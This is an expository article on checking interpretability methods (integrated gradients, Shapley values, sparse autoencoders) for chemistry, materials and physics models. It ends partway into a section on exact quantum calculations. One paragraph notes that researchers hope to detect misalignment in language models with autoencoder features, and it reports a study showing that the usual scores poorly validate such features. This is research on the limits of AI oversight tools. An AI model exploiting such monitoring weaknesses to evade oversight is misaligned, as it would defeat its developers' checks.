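# Checking interpretability methods in chemistry, materials science and physics when the right answer cannot be known

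## What is being checked when a scientific model is explained

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Chemists, materials scientists and physicists use its methods because neural networks now make many of their predictions, and a predicted number alone gives them little to reason with. An interpretability method adds a statement to the number, such as that a particular atom raised the predicted solubility or that an internal signal represents a carbonyl group. Checking the statement requires a ground truth, the correct answer that the explanation has to match, and in these fields there often isn't one. Lamens and Bajorath (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, point out that an explanation of a molecular prediction changes with the method, the network and the settings, so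 researchers often cannot determine whether it is valid.

### Networks for molecules, materials and flows

A graph neural network (GNN) treats a molecule or crystal as atoms joined by bonds. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as a code for its element. The network updates each list several times using the lists of neighbouring atoms, then combines them all into one prediction. Many machine-learned potentials, which predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them, also work this way. Machine-learned potentials are usually trained on results from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum calculation in materials science. Once trained, they let researchers simulate moving atoms with a small fraction of the computation DFT requires.

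Chemical language models take molecules as text. The usual notation, SMILES, lists the atoms in the order of a walk through the molecule, with parentheses for branches and digits for rings. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC. Because the same molecule can be spelled in different ways, a model could learn patterns in the notation instead of chemistry.

An emulator of fluid flow replaces a slow numerical solver. It takes the velocity and pressure of a fluid at many grid points and predicts their values a moment later. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) accept a black box for this general kind of substitute as long as it reproduces the original model, but they still want its failure modes understood in terms of the physics it imitates.

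### Attributions and features

Most explanations of these networks are either attributions or features. An attribution gives each part of the input, such as an atom, bond or grid point, a score for its contribution to one prediction. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that may represent a concept. An explainer is the algorithm that produces an explanation.

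Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which give input *i* the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the network, *x* the input and *x′* a baseline, an input meant to carry no information. To score part *i*, the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up how strongly the output responds to that part along the way. For a photograph, the baseline can be a black image. For a molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues set all the atom and atom-pair features to zero, which describes no molecule. The scores always add up to *F(x) − F(x′)*, so each can be read as a part's contribution to that difference. For one molecule in a drug-screening network, pairs of bonded atoms made up 46% of the prediction score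 and all other pairs −3%. However, individual scores can be wrong even when the total is correct, as happens on some networks built to follow a known rule.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the share of input *i* as

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^{R}\cup i)-v(S^{R})\right]$$

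with *M* inputs, *R* running over every order in which they could join, *S^R* the inputs that joined before *i*, and *v(S)* the network's expected output when it has only the inputs in *S*. In words: let the inputs join one at a time, note how much the output moves when *i* joins, and average over all possible orders. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so the researcher has to choose what fills the gaps.

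The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec},\qquad \text{minimise } \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

This time *x* is a vector of activations. The aim is to approximate *x* as closely as possible with a sum of at most *k* directions from a learned set much larger than *k*. An older variant replaces the limit of *k* directions with a penalty on the size of *z*.

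In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the representations of 5 million molecules in SMI-TED, a chemical language model. SMI-TED turns each molecule into 768 numbers, which the autoencoder rewrote using 6,144 features, 80 of them active at a time. One feature picked out nitrate groups, which occur in 0.1% of the molecules, with a perfect F1 score of 1. The best single neuron scored 0.056 on this measure, which penalises both misses and false alarms. When they set a carbonyl feature to zero and had the model write the molecule back out, a chain of five carbons replaced the carbonyl group.

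Features need not be chemical, though. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that many early-layer features in MolFormer, another chemical language model, track position in the text string. One responds to closing brackets, more strongly the earlier they appear.

### Three questions about one hydroxyl group

One example is a network that predicts how well a compound dissolves in water. Hexane, a plain chain of six carbon atoms, barely dissolves. 1-hexanol, the same chain with a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) at one end, dissolves better. *Semi-Supervised GCN for learning Molecular Structure-Activity Relationships* (2022) compared the two and reports that every attribution method it tried gave the hydroxyl a positive score, in line with chemical theory and measured solubilities. *Explainability Techniques for Graph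 Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports similar results with a different explainer, which marked hydroxyls as raising solubility and non-polar rings as lowering it.

A chemist will nod at these pictures. But the nod could be an answer to any of three questions.

Truth about the model concerns only what the trained network computes, such as whether it uses the hydroxyl. The network may well ignore it. *BayesGrad* (2018), which explains predictions on 1,127 compounds with measured solubility, mentions that molecular weight also correlates strongly with solubility, so a network could rely on size and still predict tolerably. Lamens and Bajorath describe a study in which attention scores and Shapley-type values for a solubility-predicting transformer made no sense in terms of functional groups. They seemed to follow general similarity between molecules, which left open whether the network had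 learned any solubility chemistry. An explainer that highlighted the hydroxyls would have looked better, but it might have been wrong about what the network computed.

An explanation is true about the label if the rule or calculation behind the labels uses the feature it identifies. If someone generated the labels with a formula that adds a fixed amount per hydroxyl, an explanation that identifies hydroxyls is exactly true about the label for every molecule. If the labels are measurements, the rule is an experiment, including its noise, and whether an explanation is true about the label is much less clear-cut.

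Whether a hydroxyl group causes solubility is a fact about nature, and it can vary from molecule to molecule. In 2-nitrophenol, for example, the hydroxyl bonds to the neighboring nitro group, which leaves it less free to bond to water, so it adds little to solubility. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) makes the same point about amine groups, whose effect depends on what surrounds them.

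The answers come apart easily. Suppose an explainer highlights the hydroxyl in each of these invented cases:

| Case | Model uses it? | Labels depend on it? | Causes solubility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hexanol, measured labels, network relies on hydroxyls | yes | yes | yes |
| 1-hexanol, measured labels, network relies on molecular weight | no | yes | yes |
| 1-hexanol, labels from a formula that counts only carbons, network treats hydroxyls as a cue for short chains | yes | no | yes |
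| 2-nitrophenol, labels from a formula with a fixed bonus per hydroxyl, network has learned the formula | yes | yes | hardly |

The molecular-weight case is the most likely to mislead, because the explanation is chemically sound but misdescribes how the network works. A researcher who trusts it will expect the network to predict large alcohols correctly, when it may get them wrong.

In real cases, it is harder to tell whether an odd explanation comes from the model or the explainer. *BARTSmiles* (2022) applied integrated gradients to a chemical language model and found hydroxyls properly highlighted in every molecule that had one, except a single compound where the hydroxyl was marked as lowering solubility. The model still predicted that compound's solubility correctly. The attribution may be wrong, or it may accurately reflect an odd way in which the network reached the right value. More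 generally, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate faults in the network from faults in the attribution method, or either from side effects of altering the data, so they relied instead on mathematical properties that any good method should have.

Inspecting the network can sometimes show whether a strange attribution accurately reflects the model. In one drug-screening model, the same group noticed that several atoms in a molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully mix atom and atom-pair information, so the identical scores did reflect how the model worked.

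A correct score for one part of a model doesn't establish what the whole model predicts. The solubility network in *An Additive MLP-GNN Framework for Characterizing Chemical and Structural Contributions* (2026) adds the outputs of two branches, one that processes the molecular graph and one that processes whole-molecule properties such as size. A hydroxyl can score well in the graph branch while the other branch lowers the predicted solubility.

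Many people now describe part of this distinction using phrases from Chen and colleagues. An attribution is "true to the model" if it reflects what the particular model does, and "true to the data" if it reflects the correlations in the dataset. The difference comes from how a Shapley value calculation fills in missing inputs. The interventional method fills them in without regard to the inputs already present, while the observational method uses values that tend to accompany those inputs.

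One study showed the difference with a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index zero, while observational ones gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model does use. Similarly, if a solubility network uses only molecular weight, hydroxyl groups could still receive a score that reflects their correlation with molecular weight in the data, even though the model ignores them.

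Chen and colleagues find a use for both options. Applicants refused a loan want to know what would change the bank's decision, and changing the inputs ranked highest by interventional values cut their predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by observational values. For biology, the researchers simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes picked from 1,000, plus noise, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. This second result concerns truth of the label, because the researchers set the rule themselves. Observational values help in the search for causes, but a gene that merely rises and falls with a causal one also gets credit.

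An attribution alone cannot establish what is true about nature. In *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry*, Oviedo, Lavista Ferres and colleagues (2021) distinguish how well an explanation fits the model from how well it fits the physics, and they want follow-up experiments or explicit causal modelling before anyone makes causal claims.

### How the truth can be missing

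Sometimes the right answer exists but would take too much computation to find. An exact Shapley value needs the network's output for all 2^*d* subsets of its *d* inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, and many drug molecules have more atoms than that. Answers about nature can be limited in the same way. Oviedo and colleagues observe that the more correct physical models often become intractable for all but the simplest systems.

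A quantity can also have a definite value that no instrument can measure. For example, quantum mechanics defines the force on a particular atom in a liquid at one instant (the slope of the total energy as the atom moves), and a machine-learned potential predicts it, but no experiment records it. This obstacle affects checks of truth about nature but not checks of truth about the model, because a network's weights can all be read from a file.

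The worst case is a quantity with no unique definition. Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which a model multiplies two inputs, *f = x₁x₂*, and integrated gradients are used to explain its output of 1 at the point (1, 1). The method gives each input ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first input 0 and the second 1 with the baseline (1, 0). Both calculations are correct and we know everything about the model, yet "the share of *x₁*" has no single value until someone picks a baseline. The same problem arises for two groups in a molecule that help only in combination, and for the energy of a single atom inside a molecule. Faster computers and better instruments can't solve it. One can only choose a convention and state it, or test a consequence of the explanation that doesn't depend on the convention.

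### Faithful or merely plausible

When the right answer is unknown, people tend to look at an explanation and judge whether it seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

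Being useful to people doesn't make an explanation method valid either. In one thought experiment, an explainer for a text model highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this explainer because the silly-looking explanations would alert them to the model's errors, but every highlight would still be meaningless.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers. This seems right when testing whether an explanation is true of the model. A scientist may still have good reason to compare an explanation with established chemistry, provided they report the result as a finding about nature or about the labels. *MPGE* (2026), which introduces an explainer for molecular classification, emphasizes this distinction between faithfulness to the model and validated chemical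 knowledge.

Other papers conflate the two. *GlassMol* (2026) tries to verify the "faithfulness" of its explanations by comparing them with importance maps from another method, TopoPool, which it treats as ground truth. It also takes agreement with medicinal chemists' intuition as confirmation. Both kinds of agreement are useful, but neither shows what the network computed. There is no settled replacement for these checks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

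AI safety has the same problem, with higher stakes. Safety researchers would like to use features to detect misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour in a model that its developers did not intend, but they have no list of a language model's true features to check against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual scores by comparing ordinary autoencoders, trained on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with others that had one component held at or near random values during training. On an automated rating of how interpretable the features were, the ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and the constrained ones 0.87. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the ordinary ones scored 0.72 and the constrained ones 0.73.

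A good score on these tests therefore doesn't show that the features are the model's own. Judging a method only by how convincing its output looks doesn't test it. Ordinary autoencoders may still learn something, since even the handicapped ones could train their remaining parts.

The same researchers also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, so they could count how many an autoencoder found. When the directions appeared with realistically uneven frequencies, four autoencoder designs all accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the known directions. The fourth, the TopK design that both Cohen's and Kenneth's groups used on chemical language models, found 43%.

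## Why continuous data strain methods built for text and images

In that last test, each of the 3,200 known directions stood for a separate concept. But many quantities in chemistry and physics vary smoothly, such as bond length, partial charge and vorticity (how fast a fluid spins at a given point). For example, no particular length separates short bonds from long ones.

Most interpretability methods were developed for text and photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to an emulator of fluid flow, notes that earlier work on them focused on language and vision, whereas the features of a flow have to capture continuous dynamics. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that many attribution methods became popular for classification, where a network chooses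 from a list of classes, while most of geoscience needs regression, where it predicts a number. Asking why a network chose "cat" implies a comparison with another class, such as "dog", but someone has to supply the alternative when asking why it predicted 15.4°C.

The methods still run on scientific data, and nothing in their output warns the user that an assumption has failed.

### A torsion angle in a sparse autoencoder

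A sparse autoencoder leaves most of its features inactive for any given input, so it suits concepts that are either present or absent, like a nitrate group. It can also represent some graded quantities, because active features vary in strength. If a network stores partial charge along a straight line, one feature's strength can give the size of a positive charge and another's the size of a negative charge.

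Angles are harder to represent because they wrap around. In a chain of four atoms, the torsion angle measures how far one end is turned relative to the other around the middle bond. Butane, for example, is stretched out at 180° and kinked at about 60°. Angles of 359° and 1° give almost the same shape, so it is better for a network to store the angle *φ* as the point (cos *φ*, sin *φ*) on a circle than as a plain number.

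Suppose that an autoencoder has *N* directions of unit length, equally spaced around this circle, and may use only one at a time. It picks the nearest direction, which is off by some angle *δ*, and the best strength it can give that direction is cos *δ*. The squared error is then

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = 1-\cos^2\delta=\sin^2\delta,\qquad \delta\le\frac{\pi}{N}$$

With *N* directions, the error is largest for an angle midway between two neighbouring ones, where it is sin²(*π/N*). This is 0.146 for 8 directions and 0.010 for 32, so 32 features reproduce any torsion angle with an error of at most 1%.

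This autoencoder is excellent by the usual measure, but none of its features represents the torsion angle. With 8 directions, one feature activates when the torsion is within 22.5° of 45°. The strength of the activation adds little information, because it falls only from 1 at the centre of the range to 0.92 at either edge. It also falls equally on both sides, so torsions of 30° and 60° produce the same output. A chemist who looked at the butane molecules that activate this feature might label it "kinked butane". The label would be reasonable, but it would hide that seven other features carry the rest of the same variable.

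If the autoencoder can use two directions at once, four directions (positive and negative cosine, positive and negative sine) are enough to reproduce every angle without error. But the angle depends on the ratio of two feature strengths, so neither feature alone gives it.

### Feature manifolds

The circle in this example is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a network arranges the values of a continuous quantity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle and saw much the same behaviour, which they report in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Autoencoders with more features covered the circle with narrower ones, each responding to a smaller arc. They kept improving until they used dozens of features on a single circle. Covering a manifold in this way is called tiling.

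Tiling uses up features that could have gone to other concepts. To estimate how many, Michaud and colleagues assume that the *i*-th most common concept occurs with frequency *pᵢ* and that the error on it falls as the autoencoder devotes more features *n* to it:

$$p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},\qquad L(n)=n^{-\beta}$$

A large *α* means that rare concepts are very rare. A small *β* means that each additional feature on a manifold keeps reducing the error modestly. Training puts each new feature wherever it reduces the total error most. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the size of the autoencoder. If *β* is smaller, it grows only as *N* to the power (1+*β*)/(1+*α*), and a shrinking share of the features represents new concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million features found just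 3 million concepts.

A single torsion angle would probably not do this. For large *N*, the worst error in the example is about *π²/N²*, so *β* is 2, well above the *α* of 0.5 in the simulation. But *β* falls as more quantities vary together. *N* directions spread over a *d*-dimensional surface leave gaps of about *N* to the power −1/*d*, so the squared error falls roughly as *N* to the power −2/*d*. An atom whose neighbourhood has a dozen independent lengths and angles would have a *β* of about 1/6. This estimate is crude because it allows only one active direction, while real autoencoders use many. Still, it suggests that the risk is greater for whole atomic environments than for single angles.

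Michaud and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders trained on real networks have this problem, because nobody knows the true frequencies of the concepts or the shapes of their manifolds. Encouragingly, when they let the distance from the origin vary as well as the direction, their autoencoders soon stopped gaining from extra features and did not tile.

Better evidence about real networks comes from language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents years, days of the week, colours and temperatures, and found smooth curves and surfaces. These shapes affect what the model does. Moving the activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" gradually changed the model's next-word probabilities.

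The group distinguishes several ways in which an autoencoder can represent such a shape:

- In *capture*, a small fixed set of features spans the whole manifold, as the four sine and cosine directions do for the torsion angle.
- In *shattering*, different features cover different stretches with almost no overlap, as in the version with one active direction.
- In *dilution*, many partly redundant features overlap, and no small set accounts for the whole.

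On artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. The group then trained five designs of autoencoder on Llama and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These were in the diluted state and needed far more features for each manifold than it had dimensions. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others represented the decade.

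This would explain why two training runs can produce different features without either being wrong, since they can tile the same curve differently. It may also explain why steering with single features is often unreliable, since turning up one feature can push the activations off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features afterwards, using a model from the physics of magnets to work out which features tend to fire together or exclude each other. The groups matched temperature, colour and political bias, plus a manifold nobody had looked for, which tracked measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The researchers regard this as a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the signal.

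The autoencoder's design also matters. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design can switch a feature on only within regions of a certain shape. In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK separates concepts by direction. It also uses the same number of active features for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. For instance, the autoencoder for the chemical language model SMI-TED uses 80 features for both ethanol and a large antibiotic.

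Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE, which relaxes both assumptions, and it found concepts that the other designs missed. They don't expect one design to suit every network, so they advise choosing a design that matches how the network arranges its concepts. For a scientist this is rather circular, because that arrangement is part of what the autoencoder was supposed to reveal. Physics offers some hints, such as that torsion angles are periodic, but a trained network may store them in some other way.

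### Choosing a baseline

Attribution methods have trouble with continuous data for a different reason, which is that they need something to compare the input with. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show that this need comes from the question and would exist even for the simplest model. In a linear model *y* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, it seems obvious that input *i* contributes *wᵢxᵢ*. That is true only in comparison with an input of all zeros. With any other baseline *x′*, the contribution is

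$$w_i\,(x_i-x_i')$$

The zero point for temperature depends on the scale. Switching from Celsius to kelvin adds 273 to every input and therefore 273*wᵢ* to every contribution, even if adjusting the model's constant term keeps all its predictions the same.

Their main example is a network trained on climate simulations. It takes a map of one year's temperatures at 10,512 grid points and estimates the global average with natural fluctuations such as El Niño removed. For a simulated 2022 it predicted 15.4°C. The group then explained this one prediction against four baselines:

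| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Tropics, subtropics and mid-latitudes, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
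| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Two legitimate questions about the same prediction can have different answers. The Himalayas are important for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century, but not for explaining why the Earth is warmer than 0°C.

Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Agreement between methods therefore doesn't show that a prediction has only one explanation. If the two methods were compared using different baselines, their maps would disagree because of the baselines, not the methods. Mamalakis and colleagues welcome the choice of baseline as a way to ask different scientific questions, which is fair as long as people state which baseline they chose. They report that this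 choice typically wasn't discussed in geoscience papers.

Two older attribution methods, layerwise relevance propagation and input-times-gradient, implicitly use a baseline of zero, so an input that equals zero always gets a score of zero, however much it matters. Higgs and colleagues sort explainers by whether they measure sensitivity to small changes, have a built-in baseline or let the user choose one. They tested all three kinds on a network that imitates a small chaotic system with known equations, and concluded that the kinds answer different questions rather than approximating one true explanation.

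A climate scientist can at least use another year as the baseline, but a sensible baseline for a molecule is hard to find. Setting all atomic coordinates to zero puts every atom at the same point, where the real energy would be enormous. The straight path that integrated gradients follows from this baseline then passes through shrunken copies of the molecule. Halfway along, a carbon–carbon single bond of 0.154 nanometres is 0.077 nanometres long. The training data contained no such structures, so the network's response to them may mean very little. The same problem applies to inputs made by deleting atoms.

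Element types raise a similar problem. Sundararajan and colleagues used a code with a 1 in the slot for the atom's element and 0 in all the others. Halfway to an all-zero baseline, a carbon atom has 0.5 in the carbon slot, which matches no real element. The problem also arises in particle physics, where *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) rejects the all-zero baseline because it generally corresponds to no physical object, and calls for one that comes from the data distribution and makes physical sense.

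For a classifier, a neutral baseline should also produce a neutral prediction, and a blank molecule doesn't do this automatically. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) describes training a network to be neutral on blanks. Each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 blank ones labelled positive and 33 blank ones labelled negative, which led the network to give blanks a score of 0.5. But two thirds of the training examples were not molecules, and the network being explained was no longer the one that ordinary training would have produced. The zero baseline is neutral for the networks in *WOMBAT* (2026), whose weights people set by hand, because they all predict that no pattern is present when the input is zero.

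### Naming what a feature responds to

Sparse autoencoders trained on language models have produced features for the Golden Gate Bridge and Hebrew script, and those trained on vision models have produced a feature for the shadows of dogs. A person can look at a few inputs that activate such a feature and see what the inputs have in common.

People don't read an electron density the way they read text or images. It is a number at every point in the space around a molecule, and chemists view it through contour plots that already select what to show. Turbulent flows are just as hard to read. An expert might study twenty snapshots that strongly activate a feature and still not notice that they share, say, a certain ratio of spin to strain. The networks' internal quantities have also become harder to recognise. *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026) describes how machine-learned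 potentials have grown to millions and even billions of parameters, with representations increasingly far from the physical and chemical ideas behind earlier models.

Attributions for fields can also be too numerous to inspect. An attribution explains one output number, but an emulator predicts a whole field. If a network forecast a temperature map of 10,512 points from an earlier map of the same size, a complete set of attributions would have about 110 million scores for every forecast. Researchers therefore have to pick one output or combine several. Higgs and colleagues add up the absolute scores across outputs when they plot their results, but they warn that this discards the sign, which is what differs most between kinds of explainer.

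Instead of judging matches by eye, researchers can search for them automatically. Kenneth and colleagues used SMARTS, a notation for describing patterns of atoms and bonds, to match features of a chemical language model to atoms, whole substructures and atoms within particular substructures. The procedure is quick and repeatable, but it can only give a feature a name that someone has already written down as a pattern. A feature that followed the gradual shift of charge around a ring would probably be named after the ring. Physicists can instead compare features with quantities they can calculate, as researchers have done for Walrus, a large network that predicts how fluids and similar systems evolve.

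Language models can propose labels too. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) object in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* that these labels come from a system that is itself uninterpretable. Human experts can judge only whether a label is plausible, and Higgs and colleagues add that experts may reasonably disagree. Tiling makes any of these labels less reliable. Bhalla and colleagues warn that if a feature covers only one stretch of a curve, looking at it in isolation may suggest a meaning that isn't there.

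### Rotations and shifts

When a molecule turns in space, its energy stays the same and the force on each atom turns with it. Many machine-learned potentials have this behaviour built in, and are called equivariant. *Preserving Continuous Symmetry in Discrete Spaces* (2026) uses a design in which every atom carries scalar activations, which stay the same under rotation, and vector activations, which rotate with the molecule. Tang (2025) explains the general form in *A Complete Guide to Spherical Equivariant Graph Transformers*, where scalars and vectors are the simplest members of a family of objects that each follow a fixed rule under rotation.

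An ordinary sparse autoencoder's feature directions stay fixed when a molecule rotates, so the same carbonyl group can activate different features depending on which way it points, even though the chemistry is identical. A researcher could train the autoencoder on the scalar activations alone, but would then miss any information the network stores only in the vectors.

Erdogan and Lucic change the autoencoder to allow for symmetry. They assume that turning the input leaves the strengths of the features alone and turns all the features together:

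$$\psi(gx)=\rho(g)\,\psi(x)=\sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)D_i$$

*ψ(x)* is the network's activations on input *x*, *g* is a rotation, and *ρ(g)* is the matrix that describes how the rotation changes the activations. *Dᵢ* is a feature and *zᵢ* is its strength. The autoencoder learns to treat all orientations of an input alike, for example by reconstructing the activations for the upright image from those for a rotated image. Separately, a matrix is trained to convert the activations for the upright image into those for the rotated image. One feature can then be used for every orientation.

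The assumption that a single matrix can do this held up fairly well. For a small image network trained on simple shapes, assuming that a quarter turn left the activations unchanged explained 18% of their variance, while the learned matrix explained 99%. The improvement was smaller for a network trained on blood-cell images, from 78% to 88%.

The only test with a known answer used artificial activations with 16 dimensions and between 8 and 32 true features. As the features became more crowded, the equivariant autoencoders recovered them better than ordinary ones did, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary autoencoders learned directions that matched no true feature but helped reconstruct many different inputs.

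The real networks had no list of true features, so they tested how well a simple classifier could identify known properties of the images from each autoencoder's features. The tests covered 180 questions about shapes and their positions, four types of galaxy in 10,000 images, and 18 types of blood cell in about 42,000 images. Classifiers using the equivariant features were the most accurate each time, even when the ordinary autoencoders had four times as many features. For galaxies, the equivariant features worked as well as the network's full activations. But the ordinary autoencoders had the lowest reconstruction errors on both galaxies and blood cells. Among the three equivariant versions, the one that best reconstructed galaxy activations was the worst at classifying galaxies.

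Erdogan and Lucic therefore warn against relying mainly on reconstruction error. The torsion example supports them, because the error is tiny even though the features split up the variable of interest. But low error isn't a bad sign in itself. On two of the three shape networks, the equivariant autoencoders also tended to have lower reconstruction error.

It is uncertain how far this applies to molecules. The experiments covered quarter turns and flips of flat images, whereas a molecule can turn through any angle in three dimensions, and Erdogan and Lucic leave continuous rotations to future work. Equivariant potentials would be easier in one respect, because their design specifies *ρ(g)*, so it doesn't have to be learned. The classification tests show that a feature carries information about the labels, but not that the network uses it.

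Fluids have a symmetry of position. A vortex that drifts downstream is still the same vortex, but an ordinary autoencoder that takes in the whole field may need a new feature for each place it passes. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, replace the single strength of each feature with a map. Neural operators are networks that treat their input as a continuous function sampled on a grid, so the same network can work on grids of different fineness. In the autoencoder version, the reconstruction is

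$$\hat{x}=\sum_c D_c * z_c$$

where *D_c* is a pattern, *z_c* is a map that is zero almost everywhere, and the star (a convolution) stamps a copy of the pattern wherever the map is not zero. One limit controls how many patterns may be active and another controls how many places each may appear in. The calculation uses Fourier transforms, which describe a pattern by its spatial frequencies.

In one test, a handwritten digit moved across a 48-by-48 canvas over 20 frames. An ordinary autoencoder kept swapping its active features as the digit moved. The operator version kept nearly the same features active and shifted their maps, even though it processed each frame separately. After training on images of 28 by 28 pixels, it also remained accurate at higher resolutions, where the ordinary autoencoder's error rose sharply. This could be useful in fluid dynamics, where people routinely run the same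 problem on coarse and fine grids.

The learned patterns were less accurate when the data were crowded. In artificial signals made from ten known patterns, their similarity to the true patterns was 0.82 to 0.94 (1 is perfect) when at most about one pattern was active within a pattern's length, but 0.56 when nearly five were. Turbulence is full of overlapping structures, so it may present the same difficulty.

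The method also depends on smoothness. Tolooshams and colleagues shuffled the pixels of small image patches in the same way for every patch, which destroys the spatial structure but keeps all the values. The variance explained by a version restricted to low frequencies fell from 82% to 67%, while the ordinary autoencoder was almost unaffected. The method is also much slower to train. With 10,000 features and inputs of 2,048 numbers, it processed 286 samples per second, against 3,667 for the ordinary version. Tolooshams and colleagues reply that the two should be compared at equal quality, since their method reaches a given accuracy with about a tenth as many features.

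These autoencoders were trained directly on images and artificial signals, so the results describe patterns in data. The method has not yet been shown to find what a flow emulator represents internally.

### A difference of degree

The contrast with text and images is easy to exaggerate. The best evidence for tiling comes from a language model, and one of the manifolds in it represents temperature. Photographs vary continuously in brightness and viewpoint, and a black image is not obviously a neutral input for a network that has to recognise night scenes. Chemistry also has many discrete features. Atoms belong to distinct elements, and SMILES strings are text, which is why Kenneth and colleagues could match so many features to atoms and substructures.

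Scientific data do have some advantages over text. Physicists know exactly how a rotation acts on a molecule, but nobody can write down the operation that turns a sentence into its paraphrases. The average climate of 1850–1880 is also a more meaningful baseline than any available for a paragraph of text.

The difficulties depend more on a network's input than on its scientific field. A chemical language model has most of the problems of an ordinary language model, plus a symmetry problem of its own, because the strings CCO and OCC both represent ethanol. A graph neural network that receives only atoms and bonds is unaffected by the molecule's orientation, but it still has no natural blank molecule to use as a baseline. A machine-learned potential that works from atomic coordinates has continuous inputs, no obvious baseline, activations that are hard to label and, if it is equivariant, internal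 vectors that rotate with the molecule.

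## Calculations and measurements as reference answers in chemistry

To check whether an explanation of a machine-learned potential is true of nature, chemists need a more reliable reference than the approximate DFT results the potential was trained on. They can use more accurate calculations or laboratory measurements, but the errors in both limit how precise a claim they can confirm.

### The cost of an exact answer

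If the nuclei of a molecule stay still, its energy follows from the Schrödinger equation for the electrons. In principle a computer can solve this equation exactly for a fixed set of orbitals, the functions that describe where a single electron may be. Each orbital has room for one electron of each spin. A molecule with *N* electrons, half of each spin, can therefore fill *M* orbitals in

$$\binom{M}{N/2}^2$$

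ways, which chemists call configurations. The exact solution is a weighted sum of all of them, and the calculation that finds the weights is full configuration interaction.

Water has 10 electrons. With 20 orbitals, the five electrons of each spin can be arranged in C(20,5) = 15,504 ways, giving 15,504², or about 2.4×10⁸, configurations. The solution has one weight per configuration, so at 8 bytes per weight it takes up about 2 gigabytes. Two water molecules have 20 electrons, and with 40 orbitals there are C(40,10)², or about 7×10¹⁷, configurations. This is three billion times as many, and the solution would fill nearly 6 million terabytes. Programs can exploit symmetry and skip unimportant configurations, but the number still grows exponentially.

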